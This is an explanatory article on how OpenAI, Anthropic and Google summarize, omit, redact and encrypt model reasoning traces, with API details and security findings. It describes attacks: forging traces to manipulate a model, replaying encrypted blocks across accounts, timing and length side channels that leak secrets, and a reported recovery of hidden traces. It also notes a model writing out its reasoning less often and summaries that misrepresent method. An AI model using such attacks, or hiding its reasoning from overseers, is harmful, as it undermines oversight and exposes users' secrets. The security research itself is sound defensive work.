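# Summarized, redacted and encrypted reasoning in commercial AI interfaces

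## What reasoning traces are and how they came to be hidden

A reasoning model is a language model that writes a long working text before it answers. There it typically restates the problem, tries an approach, drops it if it fails, and checks results along the way. This text is the *reasoning trace*, which many researchers call the chain of thought. A trace is *raw* if nobody has shortened or edited it. The *final answer* is the text the model then writes for the user.

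OpenAI, Anthropic and Google sell access to the strongest reasoning models but withhold the raw traces. Customers instead get a summary, an encrypted copy that they can store but not read, or nothing. The companies give safety and commercial reasons for this, and some developers have protested. People disagree about whether these substitutes keep dangerous information from those who would misuse it, and whether they give everyone else an accurate account of the hidden text.

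### From question to answer

Language models handle text in *tokens*, which are short words, fragments of longer words, or punctuation marks. A model produces one token at a time, and each new token depends on all the tokens before it, including the user's question. An ordinary chat model starts its answer with its first token, while a reasoning model writes the trace first, so its answer can build on the whole trace. Models that use tools, such as a web search or a code editor, can write more of the trace between tool uses.

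The extra writing helps on hard problems. In *Learning to reason with LLMs* (2024), OpenAI compared its first reasoning model, o1, with its ordinary model GPT-4o on that year's AIME, a mathematics exam for the best American high school students. GPT-4o solved 12% of the problems on average, and o1 solved 74% with one attempt at each. OpenAI had trained o1 by reinforcement learning, in which a model practises on many problems and training strengthens whatever scored well. The company also found that o1 did better the longer it worked on a problem.

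As a result, the trace is often much longer than the answer. A sample usage record in OpenAI's developer guide *Reasoning models* shows 1,186 output tokens, of which 1,024 were reasoning. The customer can read only the other 162 but pays for all 1,186. In an example from Google Cloud's developer guide *Thinking*, the model uses 886 reasoning tokens on the equation x² + 4x + 4 = 0, more than half of the request's total. Harder problems take far more. OpenAI gives a range from a few hundred to tens of thousands of reasoning tokens, and advises newcomers to reserve at least 25,000 for the reasoning and answer together. If a developer sets the limit too low, the trace can use all of it, and the developer pays for the trace but gets no answer.

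Developers receive all this through an *application programming interface* (API), which lets their program send requests to the provider's computers and get replies. Each reply is a list of labelled parts, often called blocks, rather than the page of text shown in a chat window. It includes one or more blocks for the reasoning, one or more for the final answer, and a record of the tokens used. The developer chooses which parts the program stores and which it shows.

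The example below shows how a reasoning trace, its summary and the answer differ. The problem, taken from *Thinking*, Anthropic's current guide to the feature, is to find the greatest common divisor of 1071 and 462, the largest whole number that divides both. The summary and answer condense Anthropic's sample output. The trace is invented because Anthropic does not publish the real one.

| Reasoning trace (invented) | Reasoning summary | Final answer |
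|---|---|---|
| Largest number that divides both. Try factoring. 462 = 2 × 231 = 2 × 3 × 77 = 2 × 3 × 7 × 11. 1071 is odd and its digits add up to 9, so 9 × 119. Is 119 prime? No, 7 × 17. They share a 3 and a 7, so 21. Check it with Euclid. 1071 − 2 × 462 = 147. 462 − 3 × 147 = 21. 147 = 7 × 21, nothing left. 21 again. Show Euclid, it's shorter. | Use the Euclidean algorithm. The remainders are 147, then 21, then 0. The divisor is 21. | Dividing repeatedly and taking remainders (the Euclidean algorithm) gives a greatest common divisor of 21. |

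In the invented trace, the model finds the answer by factoring and uses the Euclidean algorithm only as a check. Someone who read only the summary would get the right answer but misunderstand how the model reached it. The example shows how a summary can mislead readers about the model's method, but because it is invented, it can't show how often real summaries do so.

### Five things a provider can return

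The simplest option is to return the **raw trace**, as the Chinese laboratory DeepSeek does. According to DeepSeek's *Thinking Mode*, its API puts the trace in a separate field beside the answer. In one sample there, a user asks about tomorrow's weather in Hangzhou. The developer can read the full trace, which includes the plan to get tomorrow's date first and then call the weather function.

A **reasoning summary** is a shorter account of the trace, shown in its place. Google calls it a thought summary, and Anthropic calls it summarized thinking. Anthropic uses one model to reason and another to write the summary.

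**Encrypted reasoning** is a coded copy of the trace. The developer cannot read it but can send it back with the next request so the model can continue from its earlier reasoning. Anthropic calls the field that contains it a signature, Google calls it a thought signature, and OpenAI calls it encrypted_content.

Anthropic uses a **redacted thinking block** to withhold part of the reasoning for safety. It too contains only encrypted text, but developers can tell from its label that safety was the reason.

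The last form is the **empty block**, or *omitted reasoning*, in which the model reasons but the text field comes back blank. The customer pays the same price as if the reasoning were shown. A display setting blanks the field whether the reasoning is harmless or harmful, so an empty block, unlike a redacted one, gives no information about what the trace contained. Anthropic names speed as the main benefit, since the answer starts to arrive sooner when the server doesn't have to send reasoning text first.

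An empty block also differs from no block. On simple requests a Claude model may skip the trace, and the response then contains no reasoning block. A blank is harder to interpret with Google's models. *Gemini が考えています*, the Japanese edition of the company's developer guide, lists several situations in which a block can arrive with a signature but no summary: the request was too simple to produce enough reasoning, the developer had turned summaries off, or the reasoning involved something like an image, which may have no text summary.

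Most responses combine several of these forms. A Claude reasoning block normally holds a summary (or a blank) and an encrypted copy of the full trace, and the same response can also include a redacted block. According to Google's *Gemini가 생각 중*, the Korean edition of the guide, every reasoning step has an encrypted signature, even when the model did very little reasoning, and the summary is optional. OpenAI adds a summary only if the developer asks for one, and adds the encrypted copy by default when it keeps no record of the conversation. A developer can therefore store the complete trace on their own disk without being able to read it.

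### From o1 to the empty block

OpenAI announced o1 on September 12, 2024, and said in the same post that it would hide the raw traces and show users a summary written by a model instead. The post included raw traces from a few sample problems. OpenAI acknowledged that the decision had disadvantages, and said it had tried to make up for them by teaching the model to repeat any useful ideas from the trace in its answer.

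Four months later, DeepSeek did the opposite and let developers get its new model's trace through the API, according to its press release, which Geopolitechs' *DeepSeek Launches Next-Generation Model on Par with OpenAI-o1 Official Version* reproduces in English. DeepSeek (2025) released the model, DeepSeek-R1, on January 20, 2025, and described it as performing on par with o1. It also published the model's weights, the numbers that make up a trained model, for anyone to download, under a license that allowed *distillation*, the training of one model on the outputs of another.

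Anthropic at first let users see its model's reasoning. *Claude's extended thinking* (2025) announced that Claude 3.7 Sonnet, released on February 24, 2025, would show its trace "in raw form", with one exception. If a trace contained potentially harmful material, such as content on cyberattacks or dangerous weapons, Anthropic would encrypt that part and show users a short notice that the rest was unavailable. The company expected this to be rare. It also called the visible trace a research preview and promised to weigh the pros and cons again for later models. On April 3, Anthropic's *Reasoning models don't always say what they think* (2025) still described reasoning models as ones that "show their working".

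That description stayed accurate for seven weeks. On May 22, 2025, Anthropic released Claude 4 and switched to summaries. It told Axios that the change was a way of "better securing our models" while still giving users some view of the reasoning (*Anthropic unveils the latest Claudes with claim to AI coding crown*, 2025). The change looked small at first because, according to Anthropic's *Introducing Claude 4*, only about 5% of traces were long enough to need summarizing, and the rest would appear in full. Customers who wanted the raw text for advanced work could ask the sales team for a "Developer Mode".

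According to Anthropic's current guide, which covers the Claude 4 models still on offer and the newer ones, the visible text is now always a summary, and no display setting returns the raw trace. Amazon resells Claude through its cloud business, AWS, whose *Differences in thinking across model versions* also lists full output for Claude 3.7 Sonnet and summaries for Claude 4. Anthropic still tells developers to expect redacted blocks, although Amazon's table mentions them only for Claude 3.7 Sonnet.

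Google added thought summaries for Gemini 2.5 Pro and Flash in the same month, May 2025, around its I/O developer conference. Google's *Gemini 2.5* says the summaries organize the raw text under headings, with key details and notes on the tools the model used. Google also replaced the raw traces with summaries in AI Studio, its website for trying out models, as its *Gemini API I/O updates* announced. Developers protested this second change. In the forum thread *Massive Regression*, Google replied that the API had not returned raw traces for months. The summaries therefore gave developers who used the API something new, while people who worked in AI Studio lost the raw traces they had been reading.

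With its 2026 models, Anthropic made the empty block the default. Claude Opus 4.6, Claude Sonnet 4.6 and earlier models return a summary unless the developer turns it off. Claude Opus 4.7 and later models, and all Claude 5 models, return an empty block unless the developer asks for the summary. Asking the model to write out its internal reasoning in the answer may not work either, because several of the newer models can refuse, and the API has a refusal category for such requests, "reasoning_extraction". OpenAI also sends summaries only on request, and Google Cloud's sample code has to turn them on. Developers who use the default settings with the newest models from any of the three companies should therefore expect no readable reasoning.

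A trace can also be missing because the model never wrote it. According to *AI models are becoming unknowable* (Mills, 2026), OpenAI said when it released GPT-6 Astra in September 2026 that the model writes out its reasoning less often than earlier models, and that nobody had intended this. The Information had reported that a new technique for boosting performance may have made the model's reasoning less transparent, which OpenAI disputes. Mills gives no figure for the size of the drop. A large drop would matter even to OpenAI's own staff, who can read the raw traces, because they can't read reasoning that the model doesn't write down.

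### Who still shows the raw trace

At the end of 2026, DeepSeek is the clearest case of a provider that shows users the reasoning trace. Its API for the current V4 models returns the trace as readable text, and reasoning is on by default.

Anyone can also read the raw traces of a model with published weights by running it on their own machine, where no company shortens or encrypts the output. According to LightLLM's *Reasoning Parser*, the manual for one program that runs such models, when reasoning is on, DeepSeek-R1, DeepSeek-V3 and Alibaba's Qwen3 put the trace between two plain-text markers and the answer after them. Anyone can do the same with the reasoning models whose weights other Chinese companies have published, including Moonshot's Kimi, Zhipu's GLM and MiniMax's models. A company that hosts its own model can still choose what its API sends out.

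OpenAI hides the reasoning traces of the models it sells through its API, but it has also published the weights of a model family called gpt-oss, whose traces are open. This has confused at least one developer, who asked on OpenAI's forum why the API documentation had a field for raw reasoning text when OpenAI does not provide any. The answer in the thread, *Purpose of response.reasoning_text*, was that the field is for gpt-oss, which "offers full access".

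Google's Gemini models do not belong on the list. Near the top, Google Cloud's guide says developers can "inspect the full thinking process" in Agent Studio, its tool for testing models, but the instructions further down say that the panel shows thought summaries.

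## How reasoning summaries are made and delivered

Of the three companies, Anthropic explains most fully how it makes a summary. Its documentation shows the process from request to reply, using the greatest-common-divisor problem in the earlier table as an example.

### From the trace to the customer's screen

A developer uses the API to ask Claude Opus 5.5 for the greatest common divisor of 1071 and 462, requesting a summary of the reasoning and setting a combined limit of 16,000 tokens for the reasoning trace and answer. On the provider's servers, the main model writes the trace, and a second model, the *summarizer*, condenses it. The API sends the developer the summary. The main model writes its answer from the full trace and, according to Anthropic, never receives the summary.

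The developer can ask for the reply as a *stream*, which arrives in small pieces while the models are still writing. In Anthropic's sample stream, the pieces come in this order:

| Order | What arrives | Contents |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | Start of the reasoning block | Nothing yet |
| 2 | First piece of the summary | The plan to use the Euclidean algorithm, and 1071 = 2 × 462 + 147 |
| 3 | Second piece of the summary | 462 = 3 × 147 + 21, then 147 = 7 × 21 + 0, and the result, 21 |
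| 4 | Encrypted copy of the trace | Characters that the developer can't read |
| 5 | End of the reasoning block and start of the answer block | Nothing yet |
| 6 | The answer | The greatest common divisor is 21 |

If the developer has asked for an empty block, one blank piece replaces the second and third rows.

The calculation in the summary is easy to check. Any number that divides both 1071 and 462 also divides 147, the remainder after subtracting 462 from 1071 twice. This reduces the problem to 462 and 147, and then to 147 and 21. Since 21 divides 147 exactly, the greatest common divisor is 21. The summary contains no false starts, but a reader can't tell whether the trace had none or the summarizer left them out.

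Anthropic says that summarizing adds little delay, so summaries can stream as they arrive. The summarizer presumably starts before the main model has finished its trace, so someone watching the stream could read about an approach that the model later drops. Anthropic's guide, as of October 2025, explained that the streaming system handles text in batches, which can produce large chunks with delays between them, so a pause on the screen doesn't mean that the model has stopped working.

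The main model never receives the summary, so a summarizer's mistake can't affect the answer, and nobody can correct the model by editing the summary. If a developer sends back an edited summary, the API can reject the request. If the summary was blank and the developer fills it in, the API ignores the added text and rebuilds the original trace from the encrypted copy. A user who spots an error in the summary has to point it out in an ordinary message.

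OpenAI has also used a separate summarizer since its first reasoning model. In its system card for o1 (a system card is a laboratory's report on a model's tests and safeguards), OpenAI said that a "summarizer model" produced the summaries ChatGPT users saw, and that it had already used the same summarizer for o1-preview and o1-mini. OpenAI gave the summarizer its own safety score in the system card for two later models, o3 and o4-mini. When several reasoning models share a summarizer, changing it can alter the summaries customers read for all of them, even if the reasoning models stay the same.

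Google is less clear about which model summarizes the reasoning. In May 2025 it described thought summaries as the model's raw thoughts organized under headings. The English edition of Google's developer guide, *Gemini thinking*, says that thinking models generate full thoughts and "then output summaries". This could mean that Gemini condenses its own reasoning or that another model does.

The documentation of all three companies includes sample summaries in the first person. Google's sample, about which of three people lives in which house, has the heading "Evaluating the clues" and begins "I'm considering". OpenAI's sample, for a question about the capital of France, is 74 words long, although the answer is six. It includes the sentence "It's a well-known fact, and I want to keep it brief". At OpenAI and Anthropic, a different model writes such sentences to paraphrase the trace, though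 a reader could easily take them for quotations from it.

### What developers can choose

Each company offers a setting that controls which reasoning text comes back. None of the values returns the raw trace.

| Company | Name of the setting | Values | What happens by default |
|---|---|---|---|
| Anthropic | display | "summarized", "omitted", "updates" (in beta) | Summary on Claude Opus 4.6, Sonnet 4.6 and earlier models; empty block on newer ones |
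| OpenAI | summary | "auto", "concise", "detailed" | No summary |
| Google | thinking_summaries | "auto", "none" | No summary |

Only OpenAI lets developers choose how detailed the summary is, and the available options depend on the model. For example, OpenAI's computer-use model supports the "concise" summarizer, and o4-mini supports "detailed". The "auto" setting selects the most detailed summarizer available for the model, which is "detailed" for most current models. Developers may have to verify their organization with OpenAI before using summarizers with the latest models.

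Anthropic has no setting for the length of a summary. Its display setting doesn't affect whether the model reasons, which a separate setting controls. On some models, such as Claude Opus 5.5 and Claude Fable 5.2, developers can't turn reasoning off. For these models, Anthropic's *Troubleshooting thinking* recommends the "omitted" display setting to developers who only want to keep reasoning text out of their responses.

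Because the defaults differ between models, an upgrade can remove the summaries from a product without any change to its code. If a request turns reasoning on but doesn't mention the display setting, Claude Opus 4.6 returns a summary, while Claude Opus 4.7 returns an empty block. An empty block is a valid reply, so the developer gets no error message. Anthropic extended the newer default to its small models in October 2026 with Claude Haiku 5.5. The *Claude Platform release notes* warn developers moving from Haiku 4.5 that the new model reasons by default and omits its reasoning text unless they ask for it.

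### Progress updates between tool calls

An *agent* is a model that carries out a task by calling tools, often many times in a row. Before a tool call, several recent Claude models can write a *progress update*, a note to the person watching about what the model has just found and is about to do.

In Anthropic's example, a user reports that a login test fails once the program has been running for an hour, and asks the model to find out why and fix it. Partway through the task, the model returns a blank reasoning block, a progress update and a request to edit a file. The update reads "Confirmed the retry path never refreshes the expired token", followed by a note that the model is editing the file to fix this.

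The model writes its reasoning trace for its own use and progress updates for the user, but the API delivers both in the same type of block. Under "omitted", both blocks are blank. Under "updates", which Anthropic added in beta in August 2026, only progress updates contain text, so a program can show any text it receives as a status line. Under "summarized", both blocks contain text, without labels to distinguish them. An update always comes immediately before the tool call it introduces, but a block in that position may be reasoning, because the model can skip the update.

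The difference between a summary of the trace and a progress update matters most to someone checking an agent's work. Suppose an agent deletes a file, and a reviewer finds a block just before the deletion that describes the file as a duplicate. If the block summarizes the trace, it is evidence of what the model wrote for itself before acting. If it is a progress update, it explains the deletion to the user, and the trace may contain other reasons. A reviewer who has only the "summarized" output can't be sure which one they are reading.

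The API shortens even progress updates. The model may write a longer note, but the API returns a summary of it, normally one or two sentences. When the developer sends the block back, the API gives the model the full note. If a response runs out of room soon after a tool call, its last block can contain a fixed sentence that doesn't come from the model's note: "This part of the response was interrupted before it finished." Under "summarized", that sentence appears where a reader would expect reasoning.

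The updates are also irregular. A model writes at most one before each tool call. It writes fewer during long chains of calls and at higher effort settings, when users are likely to wait longest. In a stream, it is normal for an update to follow a pause of several seconds.

Claude Sonnet 5.5 has a setting called "between_tools" that turns off reasoning before the answer but still returns the text of short progress updates. According to Anthropic's error message for developers who try to disable reasoning on this model, these updates "come back as thinking blocks". A program that displays every thinking block under the heading "Reasoning" would therefore mislabel these messages to the user.

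OpenAI sends similar notes outside the reasoning block. With GPT-5.4 and GPT-5.5, a note before a tool call is an ordinary message labeled "commentary", and the completed answer is labeled "final_answer". Keeping the notes separate avoids confusion with the trace, but if a developer's program loses the label when it sends the conversation back, the model may treat a note as a final answer and stop early.

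### Why older Claude summaries start in more detail

In the reasoning text returned by Claude models up to Opus 4.6 and Sonnet 4.6, the opening lines are more detailed than the rest. Anthropic says this is particularly helpful for prompt engineering (adjusting instructions to get better results). A developer can see how the model first interpreted the request and reword the request if that interpretation was wrong. Claude Mythos Preview, a later model, summarizes from the first token, so it has no detailed opening.

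These lines probably come from the way Anthropic introduced summaries with Claude 4. According to Anthropic's *System Card* (2025) for Claude Opus 4 and Claude Sonnet 4, an additional, smaller model summarized only the longer traces, about 5% of the total. By October 2025, Anthropic's developer guide described the output of Claude 4 models as a summary with a more detailed beginning. Both descriptions would fit a system that shows the trace itself up to a certain length and summarizes the rest, so that short traces appear whole and long ones begin in detail.

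The 5% figure is the share of traces that Anthropic condensed, and the share of text could have been much larger. Suppose that 95 traces have 400 tokens each and five have 10,000 each. The five long traces would contain 50,000 of the 88,000 tokens, or 57%. The system card doesn't give the real share. Harder problems generally take longer traces, so the people most likely to get a summary in 2025 were those with the hardest problems.

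The figure no longer describes what customers get, because all the visible text is now a summary. For the older models, the uneven detail still affects what a reader can learn. A model often starts by restating the problem and choosing an approach, and tends to check or revise its work later. A detailed opening therefore shows more about how the model interpreted the question than about how it reached its answer.

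### Why a summary can be missing

When a summary is missing on the newest models, the most common reason is probably that the developer didn't request one. Even when the developer did, the model may not have written a trace, as can happen with Claude on simple requests. On models that let developers force a tool call, forcing one also prevents a summary, because the response starts with the call and contains no reasoning block.

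Sometimes a model reasons but there is too little text to summarize, or none. Google gives simple requests and image-based reasoning as examples, and its guide advises developers to write programs that can handle an empty summary. When OpenAI released o1 in ChatGPT, it likewise didn't generate summaries for requests that included images.

OpenAI's API has also returned no summary when developers requested one and the model had clearly been reasoning. In the forum thread *O3 model in API often omits reasoning summary despite reasoning.summary*, a developer reported in July 2025 that o3 omitted the summary more than 90% of the time, even though they had requested a detailed one. Another got summaries about 25% of the time. A third noticed that summaries usually appeared before a text answer but often not before a tool call, and suggested that the reasoning before a tool call might be too short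 to summarize.

Short reasoning probably doesn't fully explain the blank summaries. The first developer posted an o3 reply whose summary was blank even though the model had used 512 reasoning tokens before a tool call. OpenAI's guide shows a 74-word sample summary for a question about the capital of France, with reasoning effort set to low.

OpenAI staff first blamed the missing summaries on a problem in the model's behavior. They had seen it more often in long conversations and when the model called tools before writing its final text, and they said OpenAI had reversed the change that caused it. Several developers replied that their summaries were still missing, and one reported the same problem with GPT-5.

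In later replies in *O3 model in API often omits reasoning summary despite reasoning.summary*, the staff instead described the missing summaries on o3 as "known and expected" under certain conditions, particularly when the request included tools. OpenAI had improved the system that produces summaries for GPT-5 models and planned to do the same for o3, but the staff said summaries would still occasionally be blank, even on GPT-5.2.

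They also advised developers who weren't using tools to omit the tools field from the request, because sending an empty list could lead to a blank summary too. An empty list gives the model nothing to call, so the form of the request may affect the summary regardless of how much the model reasons. The advice doesn't help developers building agents, which need tools.

A fault in a single setting can also produce blank summaries. In a 2026 post on OpenAI's forum, *'concise' reasoning summary returns null since March 27*, JD42 reported that the "concise" setting had stopped returning summaries while "auto" and "detailed" still worked. The person who replied reproduced the fault on GPT-5.2, GPT-5.4 and GPT-5.4-mini and forwarded it to OpenAI. At the time, OpenAI's documentation listed "concise" as available for all reasoning models after GPT-5.

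Developers can narrow down the cause of a blank summary by checking the number of reasoning tokens, which OpenAI and Google both report with the reply. If that number is well above zero, the model reasoned and the summary is missing for some other reason, as in the o3 reply with 512 reasoning tokens.

Users of a finished product usually see none of these details, only what the developer chooses to display. One developer in the o3 thread filled the blanks with what the developer called "fake" reasoning, written by another language model. Users can't tell such text from a real summary unless the product labels it.

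## How encrypted reasoning passes between API calls

A blank summary doesn't affect the model, because the model works from its full reasoning trace. It often needs that trace again seconds after writing it.

A language model retains no information from one request to the next, so each request must include whatever the model needs from the conversation so far. This is easy in an ordinary chat, because the developer's program has all the earlier messages and can send them again. It is harder when the model calls a tool. The model stops partway through its answer until the developer's program has run the tool and sent the result in a new request. To finish the answer well, the model needs the reasoning that led to the call.

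In a *stateless call*, the provider keeps no record of the conversation, so the customer must send the history each time. That history includes the trace, which the provider sends encrypted so the customer can't read it.

### A weather question in two calls

In the example in Anthropic's *Thinking in tool and multi-turn workflows*, a developer's program asks Claude Opus 5.5, "What's the weather in Paris?" The request also describes a tool called get_weather, which takes the name of a city. Claude writes a short trace, then replies with a reasoning block, whose signature field contains the encrypted trace, and a block requesting a call to get_weather for Paris.

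The program keeps both blocks and looks up the temperature, which is 88°F. It then sends a second request with the original question, Claude's reply unchanged, and the temperature. Anthropic's server decrypts the signature and puts the trace back into the text that the model reads. Claude continues the same turn from there and answers that it is 88°F (31°C) in Paris.

Losing the trace would hardly matter here, since the temperature alone is almost enough to answer the question, but it would matter more in a longer task. In another of Anthropic's examples, a user asks for the revenue from 150 units at $50 each and how it compares with the monthly average. Claude calls a calculator and gets $7,500, reasons about what to do next, and queries a database, which returns an average of $5,200. It reasons once more and answers that the total is 44% above average. By the third request, the program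 is sending back two encrypted blocks. An agent that makes dozens of calls can collect dozens of blocks, and they may be the only record of its plan for the whole task.

For this reason, Anthropic requires developers to return every reasoning block from a turn that uses tools, unchanged and in the original order. A common mistake is to keep only the blocks labelled "thinking", which discards any redacted blocks and causes the API to reject the next request. Google likewise says that developers who manage the history themselves must resend every thought block as they received it. In June 2026 OpenAI strongly recommended returning the reasoning, saying that this gives better results for fewer tokens.

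Returning a trace also costs money. Most current Claude models keep the reasoning from earlier turns, and Anthropic bills it as input. If a model writes a 10,000-token trace and the developer sends five more requests in the same conversation, the developer pays for 10,000 output tokens once and 10,000 input tokens five times. Caching (reusing text that the server has already processed) makes the repeats cheaper. Older models, such as Claude Haiku 4.5, discard the trace when the user sends a new message. OpenAI's models before GPT-5.6 also ignored reasoning from earlier turns by default, while the GPT-5.6 models use it.

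### What the encryption protects

Encryption turns the trace into characters that look random, and only someone with the secret key can turn them back into text. Encryption alone doesn't always reveal whether someone has changed the characters, so *authenticated encryption* adds a check value, which the server calculates from the encrypted text and a secret key. When the block comes back, the server repeats the calculation. If the customer has altered even one character, the two values won't match and the server will refuse the block.

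The provider needs encryption to stop customers from reading the trace and the check value to stop them from writing their own. A model would probably treat a forged trace as its own earlier reasoning, so forgery would be an attractive way to manipulate it.

The provider holds the key, so it can still read the trace. With end-to-end encrypted messaging, by contrast, the company that carries a message can't read it. The provider also has to decrypt the trace before the model can continue, because the model can't reason from encrypted text. Once the trace is decrypted, the model could reveal its contents in an answer, and encryption can't prevent that.

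### Storing the trace on the provider's servers

The provider can avoid sending the trace to the customer by storing it. OpenAI's newer interface, the Responses API, keeps response data for at least 30 days by default. The developer's next request includes the previous response's ID, and OpenAI adds the earlier reasoning. Google's Interactions API offers the same option, which leaves the developer with no signatures to handle. Google recommends this option.

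In *The whole point of OpenAI's Responses API is to help them hide reasoning traces*, the developer Sean Goedecke argues that the API exists mainly to carry hidden reasoning from one request to the next. OpenAI's older interface couldn't do this, so GPT-5 would seem less capable in other companies' products than in ChatGPT. When a model's trace is readable, as DeepSeek's is, a developer can send the text back. Goedecke's title overstates the case if meant literally, because OpenAI can also send the trace in encrypted form, as he acknowledges in a footnote. But he is right that a provider that didn't hide its traces would need neither storage nor encryption to preserve them.

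OpenAI offers eligible customers *zero data retention*. OpenAI's *Offering Zero Data Retention for frontier models* (2026) describes this as a promise not to keep their prompts or the model's responses after processing a request. OpenAI treats every response to these customers as unstored, even if a request has storage turned on. They can still use reasoning models with tools because they keep an encrypted copy of the reasoning trace themselves, while OpenAI keeps only the key.

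The three companies' fields do the same job but appear under different conditions:

| Company | Field | When the API returns it | Storage by the provider |
|---|---|---|---|
| OpenAI | encrypted_content | By default when OpenAI doesn't store the response | On by default, for at least 30 days |
| Anthropic | signature | With every reasoning block | None in the usual exchange, where the developer returns the history each time |
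| Google | thought signature | With every reasoning step | Available and recommended |

OpenAI's default is recent. As late as June 2026, OpenAI told developers to ask for the encrypted copy in every unstored request. Developers who let OpenAI store a response couldn't always get the encrypted copy. In the forum thread *Unable to fetch encrypted content with stored responses*, one developer wanted to run slow jobs in the background, which required storage, and also to resume conversations after 30 days or move them between projects. The API didn't supply encrypted content for stored responses, so the developer had no copy to use for resuming or moving conversations.

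Google's newer Interactions API puts signatures in separate reasoning steps, but its older interface can attach them to a tool call or to the last part of an answer. A program that copies only the words of the answer could therefore lose them. Built-in tools such as Google Search may add their own signatures, which the developer must also return.

OpenAI also uses the encrypted_content field for *compaction*, which shortens a long conversation. According to OpenAI's *Compact conversation*, the result consists of all the user's messages followed by one encrypted item. In the sample, a request for a web page for a dog petting cafe remains readable, and a string of coded characters replaces what followed. The developer can't check what the compacted version kept or left out. Encryption here hides the model's earlier answers as well as its reasoning.

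### Green's analysis of the encrypted blocks

OpenAI and Anthropic tell developers to treat the encrypted field as opaque and send it back. In May 2026, the cryptographer Matthew Green examined the field and found that the size of the encrypted blocks varied with the amount of reasoning, and that changing any of the encrypted data produced an error. He concluded in *Let's talk about encrypted reasoning* (Green, 2026) that both companies were using authenticated encryption.

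Green thought OpenAI's format probably followed Fernet, a public standard for encrypted messages, though he called this partly a guess. Anthropic's format was more complicated, and despite the field's name, he found no digital signature in it. Anyone with the public key can verify a digital signature, but only someone with the secret key can verify the kind of check value Green inferred. A customer therefore can't prove to a third party that a stored block came from Claude.

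Most importantly, Green found that the check detected changes to a block but didn't verify which conversation or account the block came from. Both companies' servers accepted an unaltered block in a different conversation, and even in a different account. Green inferred that each company was probably using one key for all its customers. If so, anyone who obtained that key could read any customer's blocks, including those of customers who had chosen zero retention. The inference is reasonable but not certain, since a company could use several keys and mark each block to show which key it needs. Green advises making each block work only in the conversation and account that produced it, and this advice applies however many keys a company uses.

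He also warned developers whose products include a chat window to prevent users from inserting reasoning blocks. The check value wouldn't catch a genuine block copied from elsewhere, and the model might behave unpredictably after reading it.

Encryption also leaves the length of the trace visible. The size of the block, the number of reasoning tokens and the response time all indicate roughly how much the model reasoned. Green showed that differences in these measures can reveal a secret that a developer has told the model to keep, though only slowly. One test used 80 trials for a single byte, about one letter's worth of information. Better encryption wouldn't fix this, because the information comes from how much work the model does, not from the encrypted text. A provider could make the model decide whether a request is acceptable before reasoning about it, but Green noted that this decision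 often takes reasoning too.

Green considered his results modest, and he didn't recover any of the companies' own secrets. He reported his findings to both companies before publishing. OpenAI replied that it couldn't reproduce the results. Anthropic saw no security implications but said it might add a warning to its developer documentation.

In August 2026, a group inspired by Green's post reported recovering hidden reasoning from OpenAI, Anthropic and Google models and finding 182 credentials and 367 items of personal data in published transcripts (*Stealing Reasoning Traces from Proprietary LLM APIs*, 2026). Providers have since taken steps to fix the vulnerability.

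### Private data in shared transcripts

Developers publish transcripts of their sessions for reasons such as reporting a fault or showing colleagues how an agent solved a problem. Often they don't know what the encrypted blocks contain, according to the abstract reprinted in *Stealing AI Reasoning Traces* (Schneier, 2026). The credentials and personal data came from 315,320 reasoning blocks in public collections of code, a rate of fewer than two items per thousand blocks. The risk for a whole transcript can be higher, since an agent may add a block at every step and one working password is enough to do damage.

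Even a careful developer can publish a transcript without noticing that its encrypted reasoning contains a secret. Suppose a user pastes a password into a conversation and the model repeats it in its trace while working out how to log in. Before publishing the transcript, the developer searches for the password and deletes it from the user's message, but the search misses the encrypted copy in the trace. Summaries don't help much, since they can leave out a password that the trace contains.

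Anthropic's developer guide *Preserved thinking* therefore tells developers who remove a secret or personal data from a conversation to also remove every reasoning block after the point where it first appeared. The advice is sound for published transcripts, where nobody needs the encrypted blocks to follow the conversation. Removing them does more harm in an ongoing conversation, because if the secret was in the first message, the model has to continue without any of its earlier reasoning.

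### What Anthropic now ties a block to

Anthropic has since adopted much of what Green recommended. It now limits where a block works in three ways, which do not all apply to every model:

| Where the block works | Claude models covered | What happens elsewhere |
|---|---|---|
| After the same instructions, tools and messages as before | Fable 5.2 and Mythos 5.2 for all accounts; Fable 5.1, Opus 5.5, Sonnet 5.5 and Haiku 5.5 for accounts created since August 31, 2026 | The API returns an error, or drops the block if the developer has chosen that |
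| With the model that wrote it and certain others | All | The API drops the block without an error |
| In the account that produced it or a linked account | Fable 5.2, Mythos 5.2, Sonnet 5.5 and Haiku 5.5 | The API drops the block without an error |

In a help article also titled *Preserved thinking*, Anthropic says the main purpose is to make unauthorized distillation harder, and that it started with new accounts because it sees the most abuse there. The account rule is also meant to keep shared or leaked transcripts from exposing the reasoning inside them. The rule does not cover Claude Opus 5.5 or Claude Fable 5.1, so developers who publish transcripts from those models still have good reason to remove the blocks.

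#### Editing the history

The rule about earlier messages causes the most work for developers, because many programs edit a conversation as it grows. A program may shorten old messages to save space, rewrite its instructions, or add a tool halfway through. It may also insert a temporary reminder, such as the number of steps an agent has left, and remove it before the next request. That request then fails, because the text before the model's latest block no longer matches what the model had read when it wrote the block.

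A single edit also makes every reasoning block after it fail the check. If a program changes the first message of a conversation with 40 reasoning blocks, all 40 fail. According to Anthropic, sending the same request again won't help. The developer has to restore the original text or give up the affected reasoning.

Discarding the encrypted reasoning is the quicker repair. With one setting, the API drops the affected blocks, continues, and lists what it dropped in the response. But the model may then have to repeat reasoning, which Anthropic warns can significantly increase output tokens. Anthropic recommends the setting only while developers adapt their programs.

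The lasting solution is to add to a conversation without changing what is already there. New instructions can go in a new message, and Anthropic has added ways to change tools or shorten a conversation without breaking the check. Anthropic expects that developers will most commonly have to adapt because their own programs shorten conversations. Anthropic's replacement, which is still in beta, does the shortening on its servers. Developers who had their own method lose some control over what stays in the model's context, but an unchanged history makes requests faster and cheaper because the server can reuse more of what it has already processed.

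#### Switching models or accounts

Reasoning can usually move from a less capable Claude model to a more capable one, but not back. On Anthropic's own API, for example, Claude Fable 5.1 can read reasoning blocks from Claude Opus 5.5, but Opus 5.5 can't read Fable 5.1's. Fable 5.2 and Mythos 5.2 can read each other's blocks, but no other model can read theirs.

Suppose a developer plans a task with Fable 5.1, then hands the task to Opus 5.5. Opus 5.5 receives the plan only if Fable 5.1 put it in a visible message. Anything that stayed in the trace is missing, and the API gives no error. If the conversation returns to Fable 5.1, it can read its old blocks if the program kept them. Anthropic therefore advises developers to keep sending the whole history, including blocks the current model can't use. It doesn't charge for blocks it drops.

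The model can change without the developer choosing it. Some products send each request to whichever model seems suitable, and others try a second model when the first refuses. After a refusal, none of the permitted replacements can read the first model's reasoning. Changing accounts mid-session has a similar effect on models covered by the account rule, so the next response may be slower and use more tokens.

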